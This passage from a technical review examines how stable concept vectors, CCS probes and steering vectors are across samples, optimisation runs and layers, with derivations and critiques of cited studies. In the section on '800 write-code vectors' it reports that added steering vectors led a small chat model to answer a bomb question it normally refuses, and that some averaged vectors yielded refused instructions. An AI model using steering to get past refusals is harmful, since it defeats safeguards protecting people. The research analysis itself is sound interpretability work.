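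Whether a researcher should track the pattern or the filter through the layers depends on the use. Adding a vector to activations and removing a concept from a network both call for a pattern. But Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for concept bottleneck models, which score each input on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores alone. In these models, a precise boundary between the classes matters more than the direction of the concept.

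## How far a vector moves when the examples change

A concept vector depends on the examples used to extract it, and a different collection would give a somewhat different vector. The size of that difference is the baseline for any comparison between layers.

### Redrawing the random examples

Concept examples for image classifiers are usually scarce. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 per concept, while random images are easy to get. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore keep the concept examples fixed and study how much the vector varies when they redraw the $N$ random examples. Their measure, variability, is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries.

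For the mean difference the answer takes one line. The average of the concept examples is a constant, and the average of $N$ independent random activations has a variance proportional to $1/N$. The variability is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the random activations and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up its diagonal.

For penalised logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau make four assumptions. The random activations must surround the average concept activation, with a reasonable share of them beyond it in every direction. Extreme activations must be rare. The intercept must fall at a suitable rate as random examples come to outnumber concept examples. Finally, the vector $\beta_N$ must approach a fixed limit $\beta_\infty$. Under these assumptions, they prove that $\sqrt{N}(\beta_N - \beta_\infty)$ approaches a normal distribution, so the variance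 again falls as $1/N$.

Their proof also determines where it settles. The limit depends on the concept examples only through their number $n$ and their average $\bar{x}$. If the random activations are normally distributed with mean $m$, it is

$$\beta_\infty = \left(\Sigma_z + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}(\bar{x} - m)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the L2 penalty, set against a loss summed over all examples (own derivation). This is the ridge formula again, with the scatter of the random examples in place of the within-class scatter.

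They prove the same rate for SVMs, which use the hinge loss, but the limit is less useful. They average the loss over all examples, so a fixed concept set's share of it shrinks to zero as random examples are added, and the limiting objective contains only the random examples. With a free intercept, the zero vector minimises that objective (own derivation). The theorem therefore gives little information about the direction of an SVM's vector in practice.

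### Stability in practice

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the result on image classifiers with concepts such as "striped", a small network that predicts income from census records, language models applied to film reviews, and models that combine images with text. They computed 50 vectors at each value of $N$ from 10 to 300 and ran the whole procedure ten times. They conclude that variability falls roughly as $1/N$ throughout.

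The curves they fitted, of the form $a/N + b$, support this conclusion much better for some methods than for others. If the law held exactly, $b$ would be zero. The table gives the variability that these curves imply for two neighbouring stages of ResNet-50, averaged over three concepts (own calculation).

| Method | Earlier stage, N = 10 | Earlier stage, N = 300 | Later stage, N = 10 | Later stage, N = 300 |
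|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Using 30 times as many random images should divide the variability by 30. The variability of the mean difference falls by a factor of 21 at the earlier stage and 30 at the later one. The factor is about 7 for logistic regression and about 1.5 for the SVM. One possible reason for the SVM's small drop is that the standard TCAV software trains it with stochastic gradient descent, which processes the examples in random order and can stop short of the minimum. Variation from that source need not shrink as $N$ grows. Not all trained probes have this problem, though. When Wenkmann and Garreau changed only the random seed of a logistic probe on the census data, the curves nearly coincided.

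These numbers are easier to interpret as cosines. For vectors of length 1, the expected cosine between two independently drawn vectors is 1 minus the variability (own derivation). The fitted ResNet-50 curves all stay below 1, which is consistent with vectors of that length. If the vectors do have length 1, two mean differences from separate draws of 300 images have an expected cosine of about 0.97 at the earlier stage, compared with only 0.50 for two SVM vectors. If SVM vectors from a transformer were equally noisy, a cosine of 0.5 between two layers would not be evidence of a change between them.

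The number of examples needed also depends on the layer. With mean differences, the earlier ResNet-50 stage needs about 75% more random images than the later one to reach the same variability. In a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, the later of two layers instead needs about 35% more (own calculation from the fitted curves). Wenkmann and Garreau advise choosing the sample size separately for each layer.

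They recommend that anyone who needs a stable direction use the mean difference with as many random examples as is practical. Doubling $N$ halves the variance, and they cite a measurement in which mean differences were about 46 times faster to compute than trained classifiers.

More random examples cannot remove the variation that comes from the concept examples, however. Schnoor and colleagues treat both groups as random samples, which gives the mean difference the covariance

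$$\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

with $n_1$ random examples, $n_2$ concept examples and a covariance matrix for each group. Suppose both groups scatter equally and there are 50 concept images. Going from 300 random images to an unlimited number then reduces the total variance by only 14% (own calculation). At that point a few dozen more photographs of striped things would help far more than thousands of random ones. In a separate set of experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets generally made the vector more stable in all four kinds of data.

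### Why the TCAV score can keep moving

A TCAV score can remain unstable after its vector has settled. The sensitivity of one input is the vector multiplied by a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. But the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. Suppose the sensitivity of a zebra photograph varies normally around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it comes out positive is

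$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, this is one half for every $N$. If $\mu$ is $0.02\sigma$, the sign is wrong in 36% of runs with 300 random examples, and getting it right 95% of the time takes about 6,800 (own calculation).

These errors don't average out across photographs, because every photograph in the class uses the same vector. If 20 zebra photographs out of 100 are borderline and have similar gradients, they flip together and the score jumps by 0.2. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell and then levelled off, and they suggest borderline inputs as the likely reason. The layer also affected the variance of the score more than the variance of the vector. Two neighbouring layers can therefore give TCAV scores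 of different reliability even when their vectors are equally stable.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues dispute this. Each run then has fewer examples and a noisier vector, which pulls the average score towards one half. They propose training one vector on all the examples and replacing the yes/no count with a smooth one:

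$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of input $i$, $\tau_i$ is its standard error, $m$ is the number of inputs in the class and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the count changes around zero. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if every value was equally plausible beforehand. A sensitivity 0.1 standard errors above zero then counts as 0.54 instead of 1, and a sensitivity 3 standard errors above zero counts as 0.999.

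Another choice, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging over $s$ runs. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance of this score is never larger than that of the average if the vectors are normally distributed with known covariance. For a neutral input, the variance is about a third smaller. They tested this on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redrawn vectors per setting. This version had the lowest variance of the four they compared, and smoothing barely changed the ranking of the concepts.

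The smooth score does not fully solve the problem of neutral inputs. Schnoor and colleagues show that with $\kappa = 1$ the contribution of such an input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which reduces its variance from 1/4 to 1/12. More examples do not reduce the variance further, because dividing by $\tau_i$ magnifies the sensitivities as they shrink with growing $N$. Anyone comparing layers should therefore report how many inputs have sensitivities within one or two standard errors of zero.

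### Convergence in a language model

The most direct evidence on sample size for language models comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun used 36 datasets of two-choice questions. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A contrastive pair contains the same question twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other answer. Braun computed mean differences from these pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

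For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each smaller size and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in the later experiments.

These cosines overstate how well two independent samples would agree, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Let $q$ be the squared length of the noise in a single pair, divided by the squared length of the true mean difference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between a subset of $m$ pairs and the full set is about

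$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + q/500}{1 + q/m}}$$

whereas two separate sets of $m$ pairs have a cosine of about $1/(1 + q/m)$ (own derivation). A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies that $q$ is about 24. The formula then predicts 0.92 at 100 pairs, which fits Braun's result, but only 0.86 between two separate sets of 150. Even if the pairs had no common direction at all, a subset of 150 would have a cosine of 0.55 with the reference, simply because it contributed 30% of the data.

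Vectors converged faster for behaviours that they could steer well. Braun measured steering by the change in the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. On about a third of test questions, the vector shifted this preference in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Directional agreement, the average cosine between the difference within each pair and the final vector, was one of two geometric properties of the training activations that predicted which datasets would be unreliable. When the differences pointed in many directions, steering had smaller effects and went wrong more often. Low agreement also explains the slow convergence, since differences that vary more in direction have a noisier average.

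The other is how far apart the two groups lie along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Braun measured it as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two groups after projection onto that line. Datasets with heavily overlapping groups steered poorly.

When Braun projected activations onto the directions of trained classifiers, the groups barely overlapped, even for behaviours that steered poorly. This isn't strong evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun had trained the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, and almost any two groups of that size are separable in 4,096 dimensions.

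These results come from one layer of one model, and the predictors are correlations across 36 datasets. Even so, they matter when comparing layers. If a behaviour's pairs give inconsistent directions at a layer, its vector there will be noisy, so the vector can appear to change between layers only because of which examples were sampled.

### When more examples do not help

More examples bring a vector closer to the average for that kind of example, but they do not remove the difference between the averages for two kinds. Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats shows this difference within a single model. The formats varied in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples.

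For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The formats without an answer in the prompt had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Sampling noise cannot explain such low values for the formats that used an instruction and no supplied answer, because their vectors from just 10 pairs already had cosines above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference for most datasets. The instruction probably accounts for much of this stability, since it adds a similar wording difference to every pair. A vector can therefore be highly reproducible but largely represent the instruction.

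Part of the difference between formats comes from where Braun read the activations. When the prompt contained the answer, Braun read them at the answer token, where the model is predicting what follows, and otherwise at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to choose an answer. The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar average effects, and they tended to work well on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of formats were negatively correlated.

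In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found an even sharper separation between function vectors for the same concept, which were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A function vector is a compact representation of a task a model has learned from examples in its prompt. Researchers build it from the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, so it is not a plain mean difference.

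Opielka and colleagues also built vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because they encode a concept consistently across formats. These vectors were more stable, as expected from that selection. They also steered better when the question type or language changed, which the selection alone does not guarantee. Function vectors worked best when the format stayed the same. The model therefore contains both a format-specific representation and a more general one, and the choice of heads determines which one a researcher finds.

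More data can even make a mismatch of this kind easier to see. In the bird experiments of Schnoor and colleagues, an attribute such as a wing colour is more common in some species than in others, so a vector from pooled photographs partly represents species. They compared this vector's scores with those from a reference vector that gives each species equal weight. As the sample grew, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly, because less noise hid the difference between the two directions.

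### A noise floor for each layer

The same reasoning applies to two layers. Let $c$ be the cosine between the true directions at layers $l$ and $l+1$, and let $r_l$ and $r_{l+1}$ be the noise floors there. If the two layers' vectors come from separate halves of the examples, the expected cosine is about

$$c\,\sqrt{r_l\, r_{l+1}}$$

Suppose the floor is 0.9 at layer 9 and 0.6 at layer 10, and the cosine between the layers is 0.7. Dividing the cosine by $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6}$ gives 0.95 (own derivation), so the two directions may be almost the same. Comparing 0.7 with the floor at layer 9 alone would make it look like a real change.

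Using a floor from another layer or another study, such as Henry's typical 0.97, can produce a false result. Wenkmann and Garreau's results show that the noise can differ considerably even between neighbouring stages. The floor also has to come from the same extraction method, number of examples and prompt format as the comparison. Repeating the split many times shows how much the corrected cosine varies, which matters most when the floors are low and the correction is large.

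## Whether gradient-based optimisation finds the same vector twice

A mean difference changes only when the examples change, and a penalised probe trained to convergence has one possible solution. An optimised vector can change even with the same examples, layer and settings, because a different starting point may lead to a different vector. Comparing optimised vectors from two layers therefore also requires a baseline from repeated runs.

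### What each method searches for

Causal Direction Extraction (CDE) looks for the direction along which a swap between paired sentences works best. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations of the "her" sentence and the "his" sentence at one layer. For a vector $d$ of length 1, the swap produces the activation

$$a_B + \big(d\cdot(a_A - a_B)\big)\,d$$

Fabien runs the later layers on this activation and gets a probability $q_d(t)$ for every possible next token $t$. The target is $p(t)$, the probability that the model gives after the unaltered "her" sentence. CDE uses gradient descent to minimise

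$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} D(p\,\|\,q_d) + D(q_d\,\|\,p), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Adding it in both orders penalises the swap for making likely tokens unlikely and for making unlikely tokens likely. Since $d$ and $-d$ produce the same swap, two runs can end at opposite vectors that are equivalent, so the comparison should use the absolute value of their cosine.

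RLACE doesn't use the later layers. It searches for a direction $u$ whose removal from the activations $x_i$ leaves even the best linear classifier with a high loss $\ell$:

$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\; \min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i,\; w\cdot(x_i - (u\cdot x_i)\,u) + b\big)$$

With logistic loss and a free intercept, removing a direction $u$ leaves the classifier no better than guessing only if it makes the two class means equal. This requires $u$ to point along the difference between the means (own derivation). So in principle, RLACE with one direction has a single solution, which can be computed with one subtraction. If repeated runs give different vectors, some of them did not reach it.

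For a steering vector $v$ trained on target outputs, the objective is a high probability for each chosen text $y_i$ after its prompt $x_i$:

$$\min_v\; -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, v)$$

A vector can be optimised for a reward instead of a chosen text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

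Mack and Turner's 2024 method MELBO (the letters stand for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") has no target at all. It looks for a vector of fixed length $R$ that changes the activations at some later layer as much as possible. If $F$ is the function computed by the layers in between, a simple version is

$$\max_{\|v\|=R}\; \|F(a+v) - F(a)\|$$

MELBO is meant to return a different vector each time, because its purpose is to discover behaviours nobody had asked for. Each new vector must be perpendicular to all earlier ones.

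Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without being told which are which. It turns each statement into a pair, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No.", and trains a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ of being true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, give its loss as

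$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\Big]$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. Neither term determines which end of the direction means "true". If the probabilities in every pair add up to 1, reversing the probe leaves the loss unchanged.

### Why two runs can disagree

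A loss is convex if the average of any two vectors never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Gradient descent on a convex loss can't get stuck at a bad solution. If the vector passes through later layers, the loss is generally not convex, because those layers multiply parts of the activation together, rescale them and cut some of them off at zero. The average of two vectors that work may therefore not work itself.

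CDE can have separate optima even if the later layers are linear. Suppose that the rest of the network depends only on the first entry of a two-dimensional activation, and that every "her" activation differs from its "his" partner by $(1, 1)$. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ transfers a difference of 1 in the first entry, which is correct. Swapping along the diagonal transfers the whole difference $(1, 1)$, which is also correct because the second entry doesn't affect the output. Swapping along the direction halfway between these two transfers 1.21 in the first entry, which is too much. Gradient descent can therefore end at either solution, depending on where it starts, and the two have a cosine of 0.71 (own example). If a run ended at one solution at layer 9 and at the other at layer 10, gender would seem to have turned by 45 degrees even though nothing had changed between the layers.

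More varied pairs remove the diagonal solution. If the second entry differs by 1 in half the pairs and by −1 in the other half, the diagonal swap fails on the −1 pairs and only $(1, 0)$ still works.

A different failure occurs when a continuous set of vectors satisfies the objective equally well. Suppose the output is the sum of the two entries of a steering vector, and the target is 1. Every vector on the line $v_1 + v_2 = 1$ has zero error. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches $(0.5, 0.5)$ from a start at zero and $(2, -1)$ from a start at $(3, 0)$. The cosine between these vectors is 0.32. The loss is convex and both runs reach a global minimum, but the objective doesn't determine which one, a problem called non-identifiability.

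The set of equally good vectors can also be curved. If the output is $v_1^2 + v_2^2$ and the target is again 1, every vector of length 1 meets the target exactly. The average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives an output of only 0.5 because it is too short, but rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 1 (own examples).

A researcher with two vectors from separate runs can find out which situation applies by measuring the loss at vectors between them. If the loss stays low along the straight line connecting them, the objective does not determine where on that line the solution falls. If the loss rises, the researcher can rescale the intermediate vectors to the original length and measure it again. Loss that is still high suggests separate optima, though another curved path of low loss could still connect them.

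An objective with one best solution can be so flat near that solution that an optimisation run stops some distance from it. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) illustrates this with toy data in two and three dimensions. The classification loss used to train ordinary CAVs stays fairly low as the vector rotates, while a stricter loss based on similarity rises more steeply.

CCS can have many solutions because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when dimensions outnumber activations. It can therefore give confident and consistent scores to an arbitrary division of the statements into "true" and "false". With 500 pairs, about $2^{500}$ such divisions have a loss near zero. To move between two divisions that differ in one pair, the probe must pass through a point where both versions of that statement have the same probability. The loss there is lowest when that probability is 0.4, which adds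 only $0.2/500 = 0.0004$ (own derivation), but plain gradient descent cannot cross even this small increase.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Fabien remarked that CDE was much more consistent than RLACE across runs in early experiments, but gave no numbers. RLACE took a few hours and CDE about 15 minutes, so Fabien could not experiment much with RLACE and suspected that its poor result at one layer was bad luck.

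The form of the swap may explain CDE's consistency. Suppose $d$ makes an angle of 30 degrees with the right direction because it includes a component along which the paired sentences do not differ. The swap then transfers only $\cos^2 30° = 75\%$ of the gender difference, and the loss rises. A steering vector can include the same useless component without raising the loss, because its length is not fixed and it can keep its useful part at full size (own derivation). CDE also matches the probabilities of all next tokens for every pair, which restricts the direction more than one target word would.

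Fabien found some further evidence that gender has a single good direction in GPT-J. After layer 7, methods whose directions were closer to CDE's also tended to do better at the swap. Fabien calls this weak support, and added in a later note that CDE worked much less well on web text with pronouns and names swapped automatically.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on trained steering vectors in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They referred to a Python function, such as one that divides by four, only by a meaningless six-letter code name, and trained the language model Gemma 3 12B to predict the function's outputs. They trained only a vector added at the tokens of the code name. These vectors also helped the model answer questions that the training had not covered, such as requests to describe the function in words.

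Five training runs on the same function, with different random seeds, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. They were also not very similar to the difference vector, an obvious alternative computed as the average activation at the function's real name minus the activation at the code name. A trained vector was no closer to the difference vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Yet steering with the difference vector also worked well at early layers.

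These vectors act at an unusual place, which limits comparison with other studies. Wang and colleagues added them to the output of one component of a layer, just before a normalisation step that rescales it before it enters the residual stream. Making an already large vector longer therefore changes little, and the cosine between two vectors before this step may differ from the cosine between their effects afterwards. Still, the result shows that a cosine near zero between vectors optimised at two layers isn't evidence that the layers differ until someone has repeated the training at one of them.

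Changing the loss function can also change the vector that CCS finds. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tests several other losses. One, based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its two members, gave vectors with high cosine similarity to those from CCS. Probes trained with other reasonable losses were about as accurate, but their vectors did not have high cosine similarity to the CCS vectors. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that a probe has found the CCS direction.

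Sadiekh and colleagues tested another kind of robustness in 16 language models, namely whether CCS gives sensible answers when a statement is reversed or reworded. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, either by adding "not" or by writing a separate statement with the opposite message, and computed two scores for how coherently the probe judges each pair. In the larger models, the scores differed between the two kinds of pair by only 0.03 and 0.07 on average. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32, so the probes were responding to the negation rather than just to an extra word.

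That evidence concerns the scores of trained probes, not whether training returns the same vector. Sadiekh and colleagues trained CCS ten times for 1,500 epochs and averaged the results, so the spread between runs is unknown. They also restricted this analysis to results with at least 62.5% accuracy, which CCS reached at about half the layers of the larger models and a fifth of the layers of the smaller ones. One of their datasets has 622 pairs of statements, or 2,488 activations counting a "Yes" and a "No" version of each statement. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe could have fitted almost any division of these statements.

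### Eight hundred vectors that write code

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024), an informal report on the small language model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, gives an example of different vectors with the same effect. It started with a MELBO vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. When asked how to build a bomb, the model normally refuses, but with this vector it began to define a Python class called "Bomb".

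The researcher recorded the average activation that this vector produced at layer 16, then used gradient descent to find another layer-8 vector that produced the same average. After every step, the algorithm removed any part of the new vector that lay along the original vector or any vector already found, so each result was perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model has 2,048 dimensions, and the search found 1,558 vectors before they began shrinking to zero. Nearly all of the vectors up to somewhere in the 800s made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. Later ones mostly produced refusals or answers the model would normally refuse to give.

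Perhaps the model has one true "code" direction $t$, and every vector works because it contains a little of it. Geometry limits how much. For perpendicular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length 1 and a direction $t$ of length 1,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i\cdot t)^2 \le 1$$

If $k$ mutually orthogonal vectors all have the same cosine with a vector $t$, that cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. For 800 vectors, the limit is 0.035. At most eleven vectors could share a cosine of 0.3 with $t$.

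The search did not limit vector length, and the working vectors had lengths of around 20, nearly three times that of the original. Even with a cosine of only 0.035, each could therefore contain up to $20 \times 0.035 = 0.7$ units of the code direction $t$. If that amount is enough to make the model write code, the original vector of length 7 needs a cosine of only 0.10 with $t$. This explanation also fits the finding that the new vectors lost their effect when the researcher shortened them to length 7, since they would then contain at most 0.25 units of $t$.

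But it fails when the vectors are averaged. Averaging leaves the shared component unchanged and shrinks everything else, so an average should work at least as well as a single vector. The table compares this prediction with the outputs for the bomb question (own calculation, assuming every vector has length 20 and the largest possible shared component).

| Vector added at layer 8 | Length | Units along the shared direction | Output |
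|---|---|---|---|
| One perpendicular vector | 20 | 0.71 | Code |
| The same, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | Refusal |
| Average of the first 2 | 14 | 0.71 | Sometimes code, sometimes refusal |
| Average of the first 3 | 12 | 0.71 | Instructions it normally refuses |
| Average of the first 20 | 4.5 | 0.71 | Refusal |

The outputs depend on the vector's length, not on the shared component. When the researcher later scaled the averaged vectors back up to compensate for the shrinkage, they produced code again. This would be expected if the good solutions form a curved surface like the circle in the toy example, where any long enough vector in a large subspace works. If the response depends on the square of the vector, reversing the vector's sign should make no difference, which would be easy to test.

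The shared-direction explanation also predicts that about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code, which seems too many. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $t$ has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 would reach 0.035 with the right sign (own calculation).

A reader who reran the published code found evidence that the later layers bring the vectors together. For the prompt "How do I feed the cat?", adding different code vectors at layer 8 produced almost parallel activations at layer 16, while adding random vectors produced activations with much lower cosine similarity. The search had trained the code vectors to match at layer 16, so agreement there isn't surprising, but it also held for this new and unrelated prompt. The eight layers send hundreds of perpendicular vectors to nearly the same output, which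 is possible because the layers are nonlinear.

The researcher considered two further explanations. A model might store a common concept redundantly so that it can combine the concept with many others, although 800 copies seem more than necessary. Or the vectors might be artificial, producing activations that never occur with real text. Their length supports this second explanation, but the fact that they work on many prompts counts against it. One could test it by letting the model write code normally and checking whether its activations contain any of the vectors. Without this test, the experiment shows that steering can't single out a direction at layer 8, but not that the model itself represents code in 800 ways.

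### What the non-identifiability theorem proves

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can never single out one vector. For a small vector, the later layers are approximately linear. If $o(a)$ stands for the model's scores for all possible next tokens and $J$ for the matrix of their rates of change, then

$$o(a + \alpha v) \approx o(a) + \alpha J v$$

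where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Suppose some vector $z$ has no effect, so that $Jz = 0$. Then $v + z$ has the same effect as $v$, and so does $v$ plus any multiple of $z$. The vectors that have no effect form the null space of $J$. Its dimension is the number of dimensions of the activation minus the rank of $J$, which is the number of independent ways in which the scores can respond.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if $J$ has a null space. This requires the rank of $J$ to be smaller than the number of dimensions, whereas the stated assumptions only require it to be at least 1. A model scores tens of thousands of tokens and has only a few thousand dimensions, so the rank need not be smaller. $J$ also differs between prompts, and $z$ must have no effect on any of them. It must therefore lie in the intersection of their null spaces, which can shrink when the prompts are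 varied. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect different prompts to share much of their null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space of $J$ from the activations of 200 prompts, by counting the directions in which they vary noticeably. They found 57 such directions in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 139 in a layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated the rest as having no effect. However, if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions. The method would therefore find that at least 90% of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions and 95% of Llama's 4,096 have no effect, regardless of how the network uses them (own derivation). Pushing activations along a direction in which they vary little can also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the actual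 null space.

Their main experiment used mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, each computed from 50 contrastive pairs. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and had classifiers rate the generated text. They compared the ratings using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

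One entry in their results, 0.206 for sentiment in Qwen with five random vectors, exceeds the threshold that they say all entries meet. It falls to 0.150 with ten. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages are above 0.2, the highest at 0.29. In a test across different kinds of prompt, some comparisons reach about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

A more basic problem is that adding a small random vector tests very little, because it may have no effect. The outcome also depends on the length of the original vector, which the paper does not give. If it were 10, the original and altered vectors would have a cosine of 0.995 and could hardly have different effects. Showing that steering doesn't determine the direction requires a vector that points in a quite different direction and still works, like those that make the model write code.

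A second experiment is a closer test, because each perpendicular vector it adds is as long as the steering vector and so turns it by 45 degrees. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far this moved the next-token scores, which should barely move if most directions have no effect. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as adding the steering vector to the unsteered model did. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far (own calculation from their table).

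They also highlight the ratio of this shift to the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. The ratio lies between 0.47 and 0.73, and they conclude that perpendicular additions are less disruptive. But the two changes differ in size. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding the second vector. If every direction in a network had the same effect on the scores, the ratio would therefore be $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ (own derivation). The five values for Qwen are 0.71, 0.73, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.67, as one would expect if there were no null space. The values for Llama are somewhat lower, from 0.47 to 0.68.

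They also compared mean differences with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while Cohen's $d$ stayed below 0.26. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither had much effect at the strength used. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a negative cosine may only reflect which sign the software returned.

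In these experiments, the null space matters far more for optimised vectors than for mean differences, whatever its size. The examples completely determine a mean difference, including any part that has no effect on the later layers. Optimisation based only on the output cannot determine that part, so it depends on the starting point and training noise.

### Vectors trained at neighbouring layers

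Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It. Each run trained one vector at a different layer, starting from zero. Vectors at many layers gave similar accuracy. A vector added at an early layer might turn into the later layer's vector as it passes through the network.

Gradient-based optimisation does not find the same vector twice. In Qwen, the change in activations caused by a vector was still fairly uniform across tokens one layer later, with cosines of at least 0.8 between the change at individual tokens and the average change. But as the change moved through the network, its cosine with the vectors trained at later layers dropped quickly to nearly zero. The effects converged again at the final layer, where the average changes had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other wherever the vector had been added, except for the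 last layer's own vector, whose cosine with the others was about 0.21.

Non-identifiability can produce this pattern without any change in what the network represents. In the linear approximation, let layer $l+1$ turn a small change $v$ into $(I+G)v$. If $v$ achieves the target at layer $l$, then $(I+G)v$ achieves it at layer $l+1$, but training at layer $l+1$ can find a different vector. Suppose layer $l+1$ adds the second entry to the first, and the output equals the first entry of the result. The shortest vector that raises the output by 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$ before the layer and $(1, 0)$ after it. The layer turns $(0.5, 0.5)$ into $(1, 0.5)$, which has the same effect on the output as $(1, 0)$ but a cosine of 0.89 with it (own example). With thousands of dimensions, the cosine could be much lower.

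Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones, and neither matched the original's accuracy. So reasoning does not behave like code-writing in the small Qwen model. A reward for correct answers is probably a harder objective than writing something that looks like Python, so it leaves fewer solutions. Sinii and colleagues conclude from the perpendicular vectors' lower accuracy that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. Repeated unconstrained runs at a single layer would make that conclusion more secure, since the experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the cosines between vectors from such runs might also be low.

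Vectors computed without optimisation can also have similar effects without sharing a direction. Nguyen and colleagues computed contrastive steering vectors from several sets of questions. The layer 3 vector from a set of reasoning tasks was not very similar to the vectors from the other sets, but it still changed the model's behaviour on exam questions from one of those sets.

### What might make the vectors agree

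Limiting the length of a vector is the remedy with the clearest theoretical basis. In the linear approximation, an objective such as

$$\|Jv - y\|^2 + k\|v\|^2$$

with target $y$ and any positive $k$ has exactly one minimum, and that minimum contains nothing from the null space. In the example with the line $v_1 + v_2 = 1$, a small penalty selects a vector very close to $(0.5, 0.5)$. It cannot choose between solutions of equal length, though, such as those on the circle.

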